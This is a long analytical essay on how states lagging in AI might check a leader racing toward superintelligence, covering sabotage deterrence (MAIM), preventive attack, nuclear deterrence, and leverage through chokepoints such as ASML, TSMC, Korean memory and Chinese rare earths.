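Abecassis thinks that the lack of a clear red line is MAIM's biggest weakness. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, even if nobody built it for that purpose. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can improve a model a great deal after its main training. A foreign intelligence service has to judge all this from a distance. A recursion is also a very late point to draw the line. If the recursion produced superintelligence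 in days or weeks, as some people think possible, the follower would have almost no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years, and that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which does not say exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft but still deters Russia from sending more of them.

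In both examples, though, everyone would know something had happened, because the lights would go out or an aircraft would cross a border. A company that hands over slightly more of its research to AI each month produces no such event. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the first, mild attacks could themselves serve as a warning to the leader that it had gone too far. That would work only if the leader recognised a malfunction as a message and guessed correctly what it was about.

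Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor both more easily, but the world would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers. He does not discuss the problem that the United States is already well past any line that forbids large data centres, so a follower would need compellence rather than deterrence to enforce one.

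Inspections would help with all of this, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade the leader to accept them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because the follower can't make a believable threat without a red line it can monitor, and it can't monitor the line until the leader lets inspectors in. The follower could instead threaten targets it can already see, including ones unrelated to AI, but states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

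### Whether the follower would act, and how much it would achieve

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that China would carry out the threat. In 2018 the first Trump administration left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders would have to weigh that immediate danger against American domination that might never come, and might prefer to risk the domination. Attacking data centres would also be an abnormal response to training AI models, which is normal business today. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change once governments see what is at stake, and note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

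The leader can make the threat less credible by threatening to retaliate. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could allow rival AI powers to coexist fairly peacefully. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, because it would protect AI projects instead of leaving them exposed.

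Even a determined saboteur might not achieve much. Developers monitor training closely and can usually return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Abecassis writes that Stuxnet, the well-known computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe damage. Abecassis has also watched tabletop exercises in which people play the governments of the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. Not even physical attacks stopped either side in these games. He cautions that the sample is small and that players in a game risk nothing.

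Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made the related objection that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja describe AI development as concentrated and fragile. The two claims can both be true because they concern different tasks. A saboteur might ruin one large training run by reaching a single site, but preventing the leader from ever starting another would mean disabling most of its computing power.

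Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the threat may not stop a determined leader. They think it would still be useful, because the leader would have to spend money and engineers' time on protection, and would have a reason to choose less provocative methods. A leader that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions. How much that helps depends on what the follower does next, and its remaining options are mostly violent.

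Delaying the leader helps a close follower more than a distant one. A six-month setback could wipe out most or all of the American lead over China, but it would only buy time for a state with no frontier AI. If China caught up, though, the United States could use the same methods against it. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article counted theft as sabotage, because stealing a model narrows the gap without damaging anything. Delaney suggests that a leader that merely suspected a rival of tampering with its models might not dare to use them for military purposes.

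### How far the nuclear comparison holds

MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to strike back with near-certain success. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. AI sabotage clearly lacks several of these features, and the rest are doubtful.

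Mazarr's version of the objection is more damaging. MAD was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, so both could safely wait in a crisis. Under MAIM, each side keeps its rival in check by being ready to strike first, and waiting too long may mean losing everything. He and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for part of this difference. A nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the loss the attacker takes either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike with an even chance of success needs a prize above 102. In the paper's model of the AI race, a leader that succeeds dominates the follower completely, so the follower can no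 longer retaliate. A threat to punish the leader afterwards is therefore useless, and the follower has to act before the leader finishes.

Hendrycks and Khoja say they meant the comparison only as a teaching aid. MAIM works by prevention, so it does not need a force that can survive an attack or a way to identify the saboteur. A leader that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start, whoever causes the failure.

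This is a fair answer to most of Wildeford and Delaney's list, but it does not address Mazarr's point about striking first. Anonymity is also a problem, because a leader that does not know who is sabotaging its project cannot ask what would make the sabotage stop, and the saboteur cannot promise to stop without revealing itself.

### Progress that sabotage cannot reach

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that deterrence might slow AI for several years but is unlikely to stop it. Sabotage works best against large data centres, but AI also improves through better algorithms and chips, which researchers can work on almost anywhere. As methods improve, a given level of capability needs less computing power, and developers may learn to train models across many small sites. They could eventually build models more capable than today's best without any large data centre for a rival to attack.

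MAIM's defenders claim little more than this. Hendrycks and Khoja hope for "some years" in which states could set up something more reliable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think researchers could use that time to find better ways of controlling AI, but they also worry that rivals who constantly police one another might train their systems to seek power over opponents. They cannot say which effect would be larger, or whether deterrence carries a greater risk of nuclear war than an open race.

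Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high whether states threaten sabotage or the American government races for control of AI. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium with sabotage threats and high with a race. If they are right, sabotage threats are a modest improvement on a race. But they rate both risks as low under an internationally coordinated halt, so a halt would be better still if governments could agree on one.

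### Who besides China could make the threat

Russia is the most obvious candidate to threaten sabotage. Delaney thinks it may have more reason to do so than China because Russia, unlike China, cannot hope to catch up. This also makes Russia harder to satisfy, since if the United States and China both slowed down, China would have a good chance of staying close to the frontier but Russia would remain about as far behind as before. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state in this position might choose open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

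States with weaker cyber forces and secret services could make the threat only if they had some other way to reach the leader's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state without workable means of sabotage may see very few alternatives to force.

A runaway American project would also endanger middle powers allied to the United States, and some of them have capable intelligence services. But they rely on the United States for their defence and for access to frontier AI. A Dutch or Japanese threat to sabotage an American data centre would put both at risk, and Washington would probably not believe it. These countries can influence the threat of sabotage indirectly, for example by hosting talks in which the great powers explain what would provoke them.

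When there are several possible saboteurs, rushing to build superintelligence is riskier for the leader. Restraint is also less safe, because China can promise not to attack but can't promise that the others won't.

### Why a threat needs a promise

Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence first is worth 10 to the leader, losing the project to sabotage is worth −4, and holding back is worth 3. If the project has a probability p of surviving, racing has an expected value of 10p − 4(1 − p), or 14p − 4. This is greater than 3 when p is above 0.5, so the leader races if it thinks its project has a better than even chance of surviving.

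Now suppose rivals sabotage the leader 30% of the time even when it holds back, because they misread the evidence or simply want to weaken it. Restraint is then worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−4) = 0.9, and the leader races whenever p is above 0.35. The follower's threat deters less, even though the follower is no weaker, because complying has become less attractive. In general, if a restrained leader suffers sabotage with probability q, it races when p exceeds (1 − q)/2.

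The follower's false negatives raise p, since some bids for superintelligence go unnoticed, and its false positives raise q. Suppose that the follower notices 70% of real bids and that its sabotage succeeds 70% of the time. The project then survives 51% of the time, which is just above the threshold, so the leader races. If the follower acts on weaker evidence, it might catch 90% of real bids, which would cut the project's survival rate to 37%. But if it then also successfully sabotages a restrained leader 30% of the time, the threshold falls to 35% and the leader still races.

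The value of restraint matters just as much. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state that halts its project loses the project, which is essentially what it would have lost to sabotage. In the example, restraint would then also be worth −4, and the leader would race if it had any chance of success. A value of 3 makes sense only if the leader expects something in return, such as continued use of less dangerous AI and confidence that its rivals are holding back too. Delaney thinks China would have to limit its own AI development as part of any settlement, because sabotaging American projects while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation.

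Brief damage weakens the threat in a similar way. If sabotage only delayed the project, so that the leader still got 2 instead of −4, racing would be worth 8p + 2 and would beat restraint whenever p was above 12.5%. The follower could then try to do more damage by climbing the ladder, or make restraint more valuable to the leader.

### How the leader might respond

The follower wants the leader to slow down. No state appears to have threatened sabotage in 2025 or 2026, so those years offer no evidence of whether such a threat would work. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why governments were not already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI projects. In an essay that seems to date from early 2026, Mazarr found little sign that either Washington or Beijing was thinking in these terms. American officials assumed they would stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual contest in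 which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

Sabotage could even make a slowdown harder. Dario Amodei's argument about the lead over China and the model by Armstrong and colleagues both imply that a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. This problem arises only if the follower carries out its threat, for example with an attack that sets the leader back six months.

The leader might harden its projects instead. In the example, raising the project's chance of survival from 40% to 60% would raise the value of racing from 1.6 to 4.4. Since restraint is worth 3, the protection would be worth buying if it cost less than 1.4. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja still thought security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", though Arnold had seen some signs of improvement a month earlier. Some expert advice has since moved towards hardening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for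 Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to come through a crisis, to discourage conflict without slowing technological progress. Mazarr also puts resilience at the centre of his strategy. Both proposals come from RAND, and neither is evidence that the government has adopted the idea.

Hardening a project against sabotage takes time and money, so it slows the leader a little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if a project were immune to hackers and covert agents, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles.

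Dispersing the work over many sites would make physical attacks less effective. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American owners of AI computing power increased their share of the world's total between early 2024 and the end of 2025. This is only indirect evidence of how many sites a saboteur would have to reach, since a company can spread its chips over many places. But it suggests that breaking into a handful of companies would expose more of the world's computing power than it would have two years earlier.

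A leader could also hide its work. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would conceal and harden its AI development and commit itself to massive retaliation. So far, commercial competition has worked against secrecy, since companies need to show customers what their best models can do. The brief suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that Washington could cut off foreign users quickly, but it did not create a secret project. Mazarr also recommends hiding parts of the AI industry, alongside transparency and promises not to attack. I think these measures would be difficult to combine. Hiding data centres makes them harder to attack, but it also prevents rivals from checking for alarming activity inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a rival might then attack the wrong data centre.

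Finally, a threat of sabotage might make the leader hurry. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack. The American government was already hurrying without such a threat. A follower that threatened that government early, while superintelligence still looked years away, would at least leave time for talks. If the follower waited until the leader was a few weeks from success, the leader might put its chance of finishing undisturbed at 90%, and racing would then be worth 8.6 to the leader, compared with 3 for holding back.

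## Preventive attack and the protection of nuclear weapons

A follower whose sabotage has failed could still launch a preventive attack, using force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the researchers themselves as possible targets of such an attack on an AI project. A follower with nuclear weapons could instead protect those weapons, rely on them to deter the leader from attacking or coercing it, and leave the leader's project alone.

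### When a government would attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two RAND researchers (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), sets out the conditions that tempt governments into preventive war. Clark (2025) quotes the four conditions in *Import AI 430* from the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. A government considers what kind of power shift is coming, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The last condition includes the prospect that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

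AI meets the condition about power only if leaders believe some strong claims about it. The temptation to attack is greatest if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect whoever gets it first to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a follower has time to catch up. Mueller assumes this spread will take more than a few years even after AGI arrives, but he adds that governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief in a sudden leap could start a war as easily as a correct one.

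An attack is unlikely to work well enough. If the leader's computing power doubled every year, for example, destroying a tenth of it would set the leader back by less than two months. Wiping out a six-month lead would require destroying about 30%, and the leader would still have its researchers and their methods. The later RAND paper recommends dispersing and hardening data centres to make attacks even less effective.

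How much an attacker stands to lose depends on the weapon. A missile strike on the United States could start a nuclear war, whereas some cyberattacks put very little at stake. Mueller points out that a state has little reason to hold back from an attack if it would lose almost nothing by trying, even if the attack will probably fail. Deniable attacks that put little at stake are therefore much more likely than open ones.

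American statements have done the most to meet the condition that rivals see conflict as inevitable. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991". A Chinese or Russian official could reasonably read this as a plan to keep other countries permanently weaker.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes sense because a state that already had AGI would know what the system could do and might have less to fear from retaliation, whereas a follower would be fighting a stronger opponent over a system that did not exist yet. One analyst has proposed that Washington consider striking Chinese data centres if China comes close to AGI first.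 A close follower may therefore have more reason to fear a preventive attack than to plan one.

China might not want to attack even if it could. Mueller suggests it could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the result and put it to better use. In that case, bombing the laboratories would destroy the work its spies were trying to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

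### Whether a race invites war

Katzke and Futerman think a race is much more dangerous than this, at least on its advocates' assumptions. A rival that shared those assumptions would see an American project as a threat to its survival. They see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, which contradicts the idea that they are racing for it. The leader might keep its project secret, which is unlikely because the project needs so much hardware. Or the rivals might believe they could win, which requires a race so close that the leader might lose.

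China is only months behind and may still believe it could win the race. If so, measures that widen the gap, such as American limits on chip exports, also remove one of its reasons not to attack.

A rival that did attack might hope to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it would need to destroy only enough infrastructure to remove the American lead, using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or perhaps small nuclear weapons. They think non-nuclear weapons could make an attack more tempting, because the attacker would expect a milder response. That expectation could be badly wrong. Mueller argues that threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry in return would probably not deter it, so the leader would have to threaten something worse.

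Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments think this clearly about superintelligence before it exists. Politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States fighting a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Governments might change their minds if they could see a rival's AI systems rapidly improving one another. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. If they are right, a government might become willing to use force only when it was almost too late, and sabotage has the same problem.

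Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials who do not believe in powerful AI will not go to war over it, but keeping them uninformed seems crazy. Rendall and colleagues note that the same complacency that makes preventive war less likely can also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

### What earlier attacks delayed

Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce plutonium for bombs. France never rebuilt it, so Iraq lost that route to a bomb. But Iraq then began a much larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Iraq had no proper weapons programme before the attack and was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. If she is right,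 the attack may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Estimates of how long this delayed Iran range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the machines, kept expanding its production of enriched uranium, and built up its own cyber forces, which American prosecutors later blamed for attacks on American banks.

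In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's enrichment sites. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by one to two years, though its own intelligence agency had earlier estimated a delay of months. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made it harder for outsiders to tell what had survived. In March 2026, during another conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so data centres are already military targets even in conflicts where nobody is trying to stop a bid for superintelligence.

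American officials also considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes, but decided against it. In the late 1940s the United States had too few bombs to be sure of winning quickly, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in response. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and President Truman publicly rejected preventive war the following year. In 1963 the Kennedy administration asked Soviet leaders whether they would help stop the Chinese programme, but they showed no interest. State Department analysts concluded that an attack would delay the programme by a few years at most and that a small Chinese arsenal did not justify the risks. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Both countries went on to build large arsenals, but the nuclear war that some officials had feared did not happen.

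In all these cases the state considering an attack was militarily stronger than its target, or at least had nuclear weapons when the target had none. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is a closer parallel for a state that is behind in AI. In 1941 Japan was short of oil because of an American embargo, and it knew that American shipyards would soon outbuild its own. The attack sank or damaged eight American battleships, but six returned to service. Japan kept winning for about six months, until it lost the Battle of Midway, while the United States turned its economy to the war.

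An attack on American data centres would probably bring a similar response. The government might take over the leading companies, move their work to protected sites and stop worrying about the cost. A follower that wanted the leader to slow down and share would then face a faster and more secretive project, even if the attack had delayed it by a year.

The leader might also try to prevent an attack. Mueller writes that it could protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward the rival, for example with transparency or shared technology. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. Threats may seem cheaper to the United States because it already pays for a military meant to deter China. A follower that hints at war to get a share of the leader's technology is therefore more likely to provoke a counter-threat.

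### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a follower

A nuclear-armed follower may not need to take any of these risks. James Fearon, whose 1995 work explained the commitment problem, argues in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to undo the main effect of nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a state with nuclear missiles does not. If enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back (a secure second-strike capability), invading it is extremely dangerous no matter how good the invader's army is.

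North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny by comparison, but neither country could safely invade it. The Kim family has kept its nuclear weapons despite the huge American advantage in warheads, tanks and soldiers. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome, as it usually will when its survival is at stake.

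To escape this, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of the follower's weapons before the follower could launch them, or stop nearly all of those it launched. Katzke and Futerman also treat breaking nuclear deterrence as a condition for a decisive military advantage. So if Fearon is right, the military argument for racing is much weaker, and a nuclear-armed follower has much less reason to attack.

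Rendall and colleagues collect the opposing arguments, citing Hendrycks and colleagues among others. AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers well enough for an attacker to destroy them all, or it might make possible a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. It might also help the attacker break into an enemy's command systems.

Destroying all of a follower's nuclear weapons would be hard. A follower might have four missile submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers on land. If the leader had a 95% chance of destroying each submarine and a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and each attempt were independent, it would have only a 49% chance of destroying all 54. A single surviving submarine could ruin several cities. The leader also could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, so it would have little basis for trusting the 95% and 99% estimates. Fearon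 adds that the follower could deploy decoys, keep bombers in the air and bury spare weapons.

But the attempts might not be independent, because a new way of detecting submarines through seawater could expose all of the follower's submarines at once. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that China, Russia and the United States could then put their missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy ships. He also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any possible computer if the defender uses deception well.

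Missile defence has a different problem, because the follower can change how it delivers its weapons. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys give the defender more targets to track. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. If no missile could get through, a desperate state could try to smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. This might preserve deterrence, but it would make an accident or theft more likely.

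The leader could instead launch a cyberattack on the follower's command system, which might seem easier. To guard against this, Fearon proposes physically disconnecting such systems from outside networks much more thoroughly and relying on printed codes for some messages. Disabling communications would also work only for a time, so the leader would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

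This argument is strong for a well-prepared state, but preparation takes time. A new submarine can take ten years to design and build, while AI systems improve within months. Fearon thinks that even a state without AGI could find countermeasures, and that the leader would also need time to turn its ideas into working weapons. Still, a follower that began to adapt only when the leader was about to make a breakthrough might be too late.

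Rendall and colleagues also argue that the difficulty of imagining superintelligence is no reason to feel safe from it. People could barely conceive of viruses before modern medicine, but viruses were still dangerous. Humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it offers little help to a government deciding how many submarines to build.

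Even if Fearon is right about the technology, fear of a first strike could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a fearful state might be quick to launch in a crisis. It might also let computers make the decision, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system, which could order a launch if an attack had killed the leadership. Automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Fearon likewise thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

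Nuclear weapons protect only what a government would plausibly risk nuclear war to keep. They can deter an invasion, but they can't stop a country with better AI from taking export markets. Fearon accepts that the leading state might take marginal territory from a nuclear state, and that AI could make propaganda more damaging. A large arsenal also wouldn't help the follower if the leading state lost control of its own AI system.

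For Russia and China, keeping their nuclear weapons well hidden is probably a better way to avoid conquest than attacking American data centres. It is also less provocative, because it requires nothing of American companies and gives them no new reason to hide. If American officials believed that the Russian and Chinese arsenals would survive, they would have less to gain from racing. But they might see a larger Chinese arsenal as a sign of aggression and respond with more missile defences, which could lead China to build still more weapons.

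### States without nuclear weapons

The safety of a country without nuclear weapons still depends on its allies and on the size and quality of its forces, so an AI lead matters much more for it than for a country that has them. Fearon expects early users of AI in battle to gain something like the advantage that drones gave Azerbaijan in its 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can find them. That would help a middle power with plenty of drones and mines, though it would not protect its power stations from missiles or hackers.

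Middle powers allied to the United States also have the protection of its nuclear weapons. This protection can help deter China or Russia from attacking them, but it does not defend them against American pressure, such as a demand for territory or a threat to withdraw it.

These countries could look for another nuclear ally. In March 2025 President Macron offered to discuss using French nuclear weapons to protect France's European partners. They could also build their own nuclear weapons. Polls regularly find that about 70% of South Koreans want their country to do so, mainly because of North Korea. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, although most of it is in Britain and France.

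Fearon's argument gives such countries another reason to want a bomb. If a nuclear arsenal protects a poor country from a rich one with superintelligence, it may be the cheapest defense available to a country that cannot build frontier AI. Fearon also warns that AGI might make nuclear or radiological weapons easier to obtain, so it could increase both the demand for these weapons and the supply.

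A small new arsenal would be much less worthwhile than his North Korean example suggests. His argument applies to forces that can survive a first strike, and ten warheads at two bases could not. AI far too weak to disarm Russia might still be able to find ten warheads. North Korea also had another deterrent while it built its arsenal, because its conventional weapons could devastate Seoul.

The years before the first warhead would be even more dangerous. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Canada have all promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a secret programme would break that promise. If the United States discovered such a programme, it could withdraw its military protection and cut off access to American AI before the country had a bomb. Another state might also attack the country, as happened to Iraq in 1981.

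## Withholding what the leader needs

A country without nuclear weapons may still make something the leader cannot do without. American companies train their AI systems on chips that a Taiwanese company makes with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. Those chips also need memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Any of these countries could stop selling, or hint that it might, to get Washington to change a policy.

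### How dependence becomes influence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), explains how trade can give a government this kind of power. Companies and banks form networks in which a few members, called hubs, end up with far more connections than the rest, because newcomers connect to the members that already have the most. Businesses build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can cut other countries off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The government can also spy on whatever passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell.

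The government also needs laws and agencies that can make a private company obey. The United States and its allies had these for SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers, so they could monitor transfers and shut countries out. The US government could collect data from American internet companies, but in 2019 it lacked the institutions to order them to cut off another country.

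Farrell and Newman distinguish control of a hub from two older kinds of economic power. A country with a large market can threaten to close it, and a country that is another's only source of a good can refuse to sell. Taiwan's chip factories are a hub for the whole industry, whereas China's hold over rare earths is closer to ordinary dependence on one seller.

### The main chokepoints

*Challenges to Chokepoints*, by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, gives three criteria for a chokepoint: few substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy way to invent around it. The Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, meets all three. JPMorgan estimates that ASML had 94% of the world lithography market in 2025 (The Business Times, *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*). ASML is also the only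 maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the smallest features in AI chips. These machines cost about $200 million each, and ASML has almost none left to sell before 2028.

Replacing ASML would probably take about a decade. Japanese researchers made the first images with EUV light in the mid-1980s, but chipmakers did not use it for mass production until 2019, according to Lidovky.cz's *Čína staví vlastní litografy, bez nichž nevznikne žádný čip* (2026). China had a working prototype by the end of 2025, built partly from old ASML parts, and hopes to make working chips with it in 2028. In 2024 ASML's chief executive said China was 10 to 15 years behind. The United States would start further ahead than China did, because an ASML subsidiary in San Diego already makes the light source.

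The Netherlands would also have trouble aiming an embargo at the United States. Refusing to sell chipmaking machines to Intel and Micron would not affect Nvidia's supply, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The Dutch would have to cut off TSMC as well, or forbid it to use their machines for American customers, and European export controls do not normally reach that far.

TSMC had 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover all chips, and TSMC's share of leading AI chips is higher. TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, using an older process than its best one in Taiwan. So an advanced factory can take more than four years to reach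 volume production, even with TSMC's full cooperation.

South Korea could withhold memory chips. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue and SK hynix had 29%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). An embargo would still leave the United States with Micron, an American company that had 21%, but Micron could not quickly replace the lost supply. IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026) reports that the industry's main new factories will not start production until 2028.

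Japan makes photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to transfer a circuit pattern to a silicon wafer. Three Japanese companies had 60.5% of the photoresist market in 2025, and two Japanese companies had 44.1% of the silicon wafer market, according to 鉅亨網's *日本維持半導體材料全球龍頭地位 在記憶體領域中韓正快速追趕*. A few Japanese companies make almost all of the most advanced photoresists, and each new generation of chips requires hundreds of rounds of testing between supplier and chipmaker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*, so a newcomer would probably need several years. A government-backed fund owns JSR, one of the main suppliers, so Tokyo has more direct control over it than the Dutch government has over ASML.

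In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for photoresists and two other chipmaking materials sold to South Korea. South Korean chipmakers kept their factories running, bought photoresist from Belgium and invested in local substitutes.

China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025), China also supplied 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, and large-scale Western alternatives were probably years away. Other countries have been warned since 2010, when China, which then mined about 97% of the world's rare earths, held back supplies from Japan during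 a dispute over islands. China's rivals have since opened mines but built few refineries.

Market access and data-centre sites give states less leverage. Forethought points out that the more a country uses frontier AI, the more sales AI companies lose by cutting it off. But that risk did not stop Washington from suspending foreign access in June 2026, and while computing power is scarce, a company that loses its European customers can sell to others. A country that hosts American data centres could cut their power or seize the chips, but only once, because the companies would rebuild elsewhere.

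### China's rare-earth controls

China's dispute with the United States in 2025 is the best recent example of a follower withholding supplies from the leader, although it was about trade and chips rather than the pace of AI. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) traces the dispute to December 2024, when China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials to the United States because the Biden administration had tightened its limits on chip technology for China. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China imposed controls on seven rare earths.

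On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to buy controlled American goods. Ten days later China announced much broader controls. They covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). The United States similarly controls foreign goods made with American technology. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on selling China critical software.

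Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended its October controls for a year and soon suspended the 2024 ban, but kept its April controls. The United States delayed its new rule on subsidiaries, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). It also agreed not to impose the 100% tariff, according to Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026).

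Dropping the tariff was a small concession, because Trump had threatened it in response to the Chinese controls. The rule on subsidiaries was already American policy when China acted, so China did win some relief from American technology controls. But Trump said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its best, would still not go to China. Beijing had told its biggest technology companies not to buy Nvidia's AI chips, so the dispute is a poor test of whether China could have forced Washington to sell them.

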